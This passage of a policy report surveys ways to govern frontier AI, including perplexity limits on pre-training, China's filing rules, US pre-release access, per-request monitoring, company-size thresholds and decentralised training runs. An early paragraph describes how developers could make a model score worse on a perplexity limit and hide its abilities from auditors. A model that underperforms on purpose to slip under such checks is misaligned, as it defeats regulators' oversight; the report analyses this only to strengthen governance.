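He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better. The limit would be an industry standard, not a law. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The limit would cover a new design that reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute, and it would apply equally to models trained at one site or fifty.

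In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project supports such a limit but considers it weaker than other ways of slowing development. One concern is that developers could manipulate the measure. Companies normally want good test scores, but under this limit a company would benefit from making its model look worse than it is. In an extreme example, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this but might miss subtler tricks. To catch those, they would need to read the training software and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

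Differences in how companies split text into tokens cause a more ordinary problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token lower. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, but one splits them into 200 tokens and the other into 250:

200 tokens × 0.80 = 160

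250 tokens × 0.64 = 160

The second model appears to be past the limit only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives 0.16 for both models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set. That would help, provided the scores were also adjusted for length and developers did not train on the test set.

A limit on pre-training would also leave developers free to improve models through reinforcement learning and other later methods. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. If leading companies followed the same pattern, a limit could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure whether they would, especially if the limit led them to put more effort into later training.

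As with a delay to large training runs, companies would keep discovering better methods in the meantime, and capabilities could jump once somebody used them. Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted this build-up of unused methods. Even so, they think a simple perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would provide more time and developers could improve the standard later. This seems right for companies that agree to take part. The limit would do little about a volunteer network, which has no part in the negotiations and would be far from the limit anyway.

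### China's filing system

A rule based on deployment applies when someone offers a model to users. China has had one since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider submits its documents to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office makes the final decision. Services that use another company's approved model generally follow a simpler local registration procedure.

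A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. For example, the provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone else. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national filing.

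The system has no compute threshold, so the provider of a public chatbot must file even if its model is small or unusual. But the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar problems, and a model could pass them while being very good at hacking. The measures also exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything.

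### American access before release

The United States started its own pre-release checks in 2026, but little about them is public. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

In practice, the government has gone further. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on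 unspecified criteria". The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework.

The public therefore knows about the 30-day period and some of the interventions, but not which models qualify, what the tests measure or what result would block a release. The government could be using capability tests that catch efficient models below 10^26 FLOP, or it could be watching only a few famous companies. Keeping some test questions secret may be reasonable, since publishing them would help developers prepare. Secrecy about the criteria is harder to justify, because companies cannot plan for rules they have not seen and outsiders cannot check whether similar models are treated alike.

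According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a more formal system, in which a self-regulatory organisation would set legally binding rules for all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court.

### Monitoring each use

Checks before release cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model. A company that runs a model for its customers can keep monitoring it after release, since every request passes through its servers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI at this stage, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He finds that 15 build on features companies already offer commercially.

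| Purpose | Mechanisms reviewed | With a commercial basis now | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Counting the tokens in each request; linking requests to an account |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signed records of an AI agent's actions; access to a model's written reasoning |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Filters on answers; limits on the number of requests; suspending customers |

These mechanisms could catch activity that a compute threshold misses. A provider can see from token counts when a customer uses a lot of inference compute on a modest model, and from records of an agent's actions what the agent does with its tools. The provider usually decides what counts as misuse under its own terms of service, and can slow, suspend or close an account in response. A government could require providers to keep such records or report certain uses.

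Verification is the least developed of the three. Companies could run models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of which software it ran. The hardware exists, but companies do not offer this proof for ordinary requests to their models. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative, but they are still far too slow for the largest models. Until such methods improve, regulators mostly have to trust the companies' records.

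Ansari also rates each of the 20 mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate when a state runs the model itself, and 17 are plainly inadequate. This is unsurprising, since companies built most of these mechanisms to control their customers, not to let outsiders control the company. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

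Monitoring every request also affects many more people than monitoring training runs. The records can contain private conversations, so companies limit how long they keep them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for no retention. An investigator who learns of a problem two months later may find no records.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends no requests to a provider, so there is no shared record to inspect. They can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Filters on a company's servers would still work after such retraining, but only for people who use its service. Monitoring each use therefore works well for supervising large commercial services but poorly for Covenant-72B, which anyone can download.

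### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company because of its size or activity, regardless of which models it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose this as the main approach for the most advanced AI. Their sample law would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and legislators could base the threshold on compute spending instead.

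The company's accounts would show whether it was covered, and a regulator or court would settle disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open the company's duties, which could range from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. One possibility is to require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models a company is training, storing or using, so that nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

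Rules triggered by company size handle new designs inside large companies well. Suppose a company uses its best model to discover a method that cuts training compute 100-fold. Its next model might stay below every compute threshold, but the company would still have to report on it. The company would also have to report on a system of many small models working together, or on a powerful model that it never releases. A regulator could also ask about risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as weak protection for a secret training method.

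Ball and Ramakrishnan also give a reason to prefer company size to dangerous capabilities as a trigger. If a company takes on new duties only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has an incentive not to look. A company that is already covered has less reason to avoid testing.

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. Only a few companies spend this much on AI, so an artificial split would be fairly obvious.

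California's SB 53 uses company size in a more limited way. Its $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, matters only for a company that has also trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The test reduces the number of companies with the heaviest duties but adds none that the compute threshold misses. Once a large company is covered, the state has that company's safety framework and a channel for questions, which helps indirectly with new designs. A later model below 10^26 would still fall outside most of the duties.

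Revenue is also a poor guide to research activity, because a company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. The table applies these rules to four imaginary cases, each with a model trained using 10^24 FLOP.

| Case | EU designation (law) | China's filing system (law) | $1 billion research test (proposal) | SB 53's large-developer rules (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company offers an efficient new model to the public | Possible | Applies if the service is open to the public in mainland China | Covered | Company covered only if it has trained another model above 10^26; this model is not |
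| Large company uses the model only internally | Doubtful | Does not apply | Covered | Same as above |
| Startup spends $1.2 billion on research and has no revenue or public product | Doubtful | Does not apply | Covered | Not covered |
| Volunteer network publishes the model for download | Possible, if someone can be held responsible as provider | Applies only to someone who offers a public service with it | Not covered | Not covered |

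Volunteer networks escape the company-based rules because they are cheap and have little or no revenue. Covenant-72B shows by how much. At $50 an hour for each participant's equipment, its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost roughly $1 million. At the same cost per operation, a network could reach the EU's threshold for about

$1 million × 10^25 ÷ (4.8 × 10^23) ≈ $21 million

or about 2% of the sample spending limit. Lowering the limit to $20 million would catch such a run only if the law treated all the contributors' spending as one organisation's. It would also cover many ordinary startups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid.

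They accept that their approach could miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Strict rules on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead do more to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models. That would reduce the damage from a model whose developer regulators had not found, but governments would need to start before they knew which model to worry about.

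## Early warning from public evidence and the revision of thresholds

Protecting critical infrastructure takes years, so governments benefit from noticing a new training method while the models it produces are still harmless. Much of the evidence is public, because open training projects announce their plans, report progress and often release the model at several points during training. Officials can study all of this without new legal powers or a developer's cooperation. Secret projects leave no such evidence, so the public evidence mainly shows what is technically possible. A government should assume that a well-funded secret project could do at least as well.

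### What open projects reveal

Covenant-72B shows how much warning an announcement can give. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the team behind the run, says that training began on 12 September 2025 and would cover at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Any reader could then estimate the total:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is within 10% of the final figure of 4.8 × 10^23. The team announced the finished model on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), about six months after training began.

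Plans are also not always carried out. An April 2026 article by BlockEden.xyz describes a trillion-parameter run planned for the same part of the Bittensor network after Covenant AI had left it. In August, this part of the network produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

Blockchain records show activity during a run. They are time-stamped and hard to alter afterwards, so they are good evidence that certain accounts submitted work and received rewards. But the number of accounts does not show how many people or chips took part, because one person can open many accounts and one account can have many chips behind it. The record is also incomplete. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues kept the updates off the blockchain, in storage that participants rented. To check the work later, an investigator would have needed to copy those files during the run.

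Reported speeds can mislead as well. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025. At that speed, the whole run would have taken about six days:

(4.8 × 10^23) ÷ (9 × 10^17) ≈ 530,000 seconds

Yet the run was still going more than three months after it began. The reported speed may be what the machines could do in theory, or it may include computation that did not contribute to the run. Officials would get a better estimate by multiplying parameters by tokens, as above.

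Some projects also publish a loss curve, a graph of the model's error as training proceeds. Avraham and colleagues provided a public dashboard for the Agora run. An operator could invent such a curve, but this is harder if the project also publishes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), because anyone can download them and measure their error. A series of checkpoints with falling error is good evidence that somebody trained the model, but it does not show where they trained it, on whose chips or with how much compute.

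A single checkpoint proves even less. For example, *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* is a downloadable model with about 110 billion parameters, all random numbers, because greyAll published it untrained as a starting point for other people's work.

New methods usually appear in papers and code before anyone uses them in a large run. Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023, about a year before INTELLECT-1 and more than two years before Covenant-72B. Epoch AI has reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training and published an annotated database of them, which would save a government much of the initial work. Officials could also run published code to test whether a method works as described. However, companies may not publish their best methods.

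Small training runs can give early warning of what larger ones will achieve. Open Athena used runs 300 times smaller than the full run to publicly predict how well its Marin model would do on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text. If such predictions prove reliable, a regulator could assess a new design from a run of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP before anyone used that design in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

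### A contest instead of a shared run

Some collaborations are public but still impossible to measure in FLOP. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the documentation for the model released in August 2026, describes a 70-day contest on Bittensor. Contributors took the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked, and submitted the result as a challenger. Each duel worked as follows:

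1. A program ran the champion and the challenger on the same passages of text, each 2,048 tokens long, and measured their errors.
2. It calculated the challenger's average improvement, then resampled the results 10,000 times to estimate how much of the improvement might be luck.
3. The challenger became champion only if even a cautious estimate of its improvement exceeded a set minimum.

The contest had 2,163 duels and 203 changes of champion, and the best model was the 191st champion. The duels are good evidence that the model kept improving on the contest's own text. But the documentation does not include total training compute, and each contributor chose their own data, hardware and training time. Some contributors could have trained on a stronger model's answers. Contributors also did not need to exchange updates during training, so a search for the traffic of a low-communication run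 would have found only occasional uploads of finished models.

Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU with less than an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, which scored 67.1%. dendriteholdings warns that nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the documentation does not say whether anyone checked the training data for test questions. If the scores are right, decentralised models became considerably more capable in five months without getting bigger, and a regulator that watched only the size of runs would have missed this.

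### Indicators that could prompt a review

A government could track a few publicly available numbers and decide in advance what level of each would prompt it to review its rules. One useful number is how many chips an open training run uses at once. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Clark estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands. He still calls distributed training "an important technology to track".

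The table is this report's own illustration. No government has adopted these indicators or review levels.

| Indicator | Latest public figure | Source | Level that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest decentralised run | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Lidin and colleagues | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Data-centre chips at work at once in a decentralised run | About 160 | Clark | 1,000 of similar speed |
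| Largest run mostly on consumer graphics cards | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Avraham and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP |
| Efficiency lost in going from one site to eight | Equivalent to 1.5 times less compute | Epoch AI | 1.2 times or less, on a model above 10 billion parameters |
| Smallest decentralised model to match Covenant-72B on MMLU | 8.6 billion parameters, unconfirmed | dendriteholdings | Independent confirmation of this result |

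The first level, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is a little under a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the compute used in decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, a run at the first level would come about five months before one at the EU's threshold. At fivefold growth, the gap would be nine months. The second indicator would give earlier warning of a run at the first level, because 1,000 chips like those used for Covenant-72B, running for as long and as efficiently, would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations. The third indicator would weaken the case for leaving graphics cards out of a chip register.

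The share of AI chips privately owned outside the large companies would be another good indicator, but it is hard to measure. Epoch AI has estimated the share at the largest single site, but that is little help in working out who owns the other chips or who would lend them to a training run.

### When a decentralised run might pass the thresholds

If the largest decentralised run grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to reach a threshold is

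years = ln(threshold ÷ current size) ÷ ln(g)

The EU's threshold is about 20.8 times the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B. At 20-fold annual growth, decentralised training runs would reach it in ln(20.8) ÷ ln(20), or about 1.0 year. The table also uses fivefold annual growth, roughly the pace between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

| Growth per year | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
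|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 year (March 2027) | 1.8 years (December 2027) |
| Fivefold | 1.9 years (early 2028) | 3.3 years (mid-2029) |

By early December 2026, the largest run should have reached about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the faster path and 1.6 × 10^24 on the slower one. No decentralised run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have become public since March. The Agora run was much smaller, and the compute used for Teutonic-I is unknown.

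This is only weak evidence against 20-fold growth, because records come in jumps. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1. If the next record takes as long, it will arrive around June 2027. It would then have to reach 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to match fivefold growth, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match 20-fold growth.

An open training run of 10^25 FLOP would probably be visible well before it finished. To reach that total in the time Covenant-72B took, with the same equipment and efficiency, an organiser would need more than 400 participants at once instead of about 20. The date of such a run matters because, as Epoch AI points out, decentralised projects limit the size of model that regulation can reach if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres.

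### False alarms and small developers

Parameter counts make poor alarms. Orion-100B was larger than Covenant-72B but had barely begun training when Macrocosmos stopped it, for cost reasons according to Cruz. The untrained 110-billion-parameter model uses only about 7.3 billion of its parameters for each token, so reaching the EU's threshold would take

10^25 ÷ (6 × 7.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens

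or about 230 trillion, nearly 13 times as many as Open Athena planned for Marin. A regulator that reacted to every announcement of a very large model would have opened at least three inquiries in 2026, counting the planned trillion-parameter run, and found little in any of them.

Regulators have few people to follow up alerts. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the AI Office's enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each alert took two people two weeks and the unit could give a tenth of its time to alerts, it could handle about 40 a year. Most of these should end after someone has estimated training compute as 6ND from published figures, without contacting the developer.

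Small developers should not have to file anything just because an indicator has reached its review level. Besides adding costs, a filing duty triggered by publication would give open projects a reason to publish less, and the government would lose its best source of information. Officials could accept a project's public records in place of a report, and question developers directly only about runs that are approaching a legal threshold or have results that officials cannot explain from public evidence.

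### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another three.

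Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice called for a higher threshold too, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

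Progress since then has been slow. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which matter more for efficient models below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

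The Commission has reasons both to raise its compute threshold and to lower it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a spokesman, apparently for the Commission, who said that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would also exclude more of the capable models trained with less compute.

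California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. It can only advise, so any change needs a vote in the legislature. In early December 2026, the threshold remained at 10^26 operations.

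### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at the same number of FLOP until somebody changes it. An efficiency-indexed threshold falls as training methods improve, so that it keeps covering models of about the same capability. A frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training runs. For the EU, the three could be

fixed: T = 10^25

indexed: T = 10^25 ÷ a^t

relative: T = s × (compute of the largest run)

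Here a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, t is the number of years since 2024 and s is a chosen share. Suppose that a is 3, s is a tenth and the largest run in 2026 uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The table shows which models would exceed each threshold if developers trained them in 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed: 10^25 | Indexed: 1.1 × 10^24 | Relative: 5 × 10^25 |
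|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Below | Below | Below |
| Marin | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Largest run (assumed) | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

A fixed threshold is the easiest for developers to plan around, but it gradually comes to cover smaller companies, and it misses efficient models. A frontier-relative threshold solves the first problem because models like Llama fall below it as the largest training runs grow. But it would miss a decentralised run that stayed 1,000 times smaller than those at the frontier, however capable the model became. A company would also need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which is often secret. A regulator could publish a new figure once a year, but it would first have to get this information.

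Of the three, indexing is the best at catching efficient models but also the most likely to burden small developers. By 2027 the indexed threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeating the Covenant-72B training run would then exceed it, although that model performed about as well as one from 2023. The formula assumes that every developer uses the best available methods, but many do not.

The result also depends heavily on the value of a, which nobody knows well. If a is 10, Epoch AI's best guess, instead of 3, the indexed threshold for 2026 would be only 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally starts to regard a language model as general-purpose at that level, so nearly every general-purpose language model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Estimates of a are too uncertain to change legal duties automatically and are better used to decide when officials should review a threshold.

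*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. It also suggests that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. The study does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

A law could also use more than one threshold. *Advanced AI technical state of play*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes an extra tier of EU rules for the next generations of models, with its own compute threshold and stricter requirements. If the strictest duties applied only above a threshold that rose with the frontier, the lower threshold could stay where it is, or even fall, and trigger little more than a short notification. That would suit small developers better than a single threshold with heavy duties.

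### What governments have said and forecast

Governments have said very little about decentralised training, and there is no public sign that any has proposed a reporting rule or threshold specifically for it. The closest official text is the passage in the Commission's guidelines about models that several organisations develop together, which helps to identify the provider but not to find the training run. New methods have received slightly more attention, as the EU's revision clause and the spokesman's comment about DeepSeek show. The revoked US order responded more concretely to specialised systems by setting a lower threshold for biological models.

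Official forecasting of AI progress has a short record, and the thresholds are the best evidence of it. EU legislators chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi. The number was reasonable when legislators chose it, and they foresaw that it would need updating, but the EU has so far failed to act on that forecast.

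Several proposals would give governments more capacity to forecast. The experts who worked on the EU's code wanted the AI Office to have many more staff and a new foresight team, according to MLex. In the United States, the Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to improve their analysis of foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without other countries' cooperation. These agencies could look for secret projects that leave no public evidence, although the recommendation is not specifically about decentralised training.

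More staff would not settle every disagreement about the trend. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models starting a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. An official forecaster would have to say in advance which measure it would use. It could, for example, publish the probability that a decentralised run will pass 10^25 FLOP before the end of 2027, update it every few months, and let outsiders score the forecasts.
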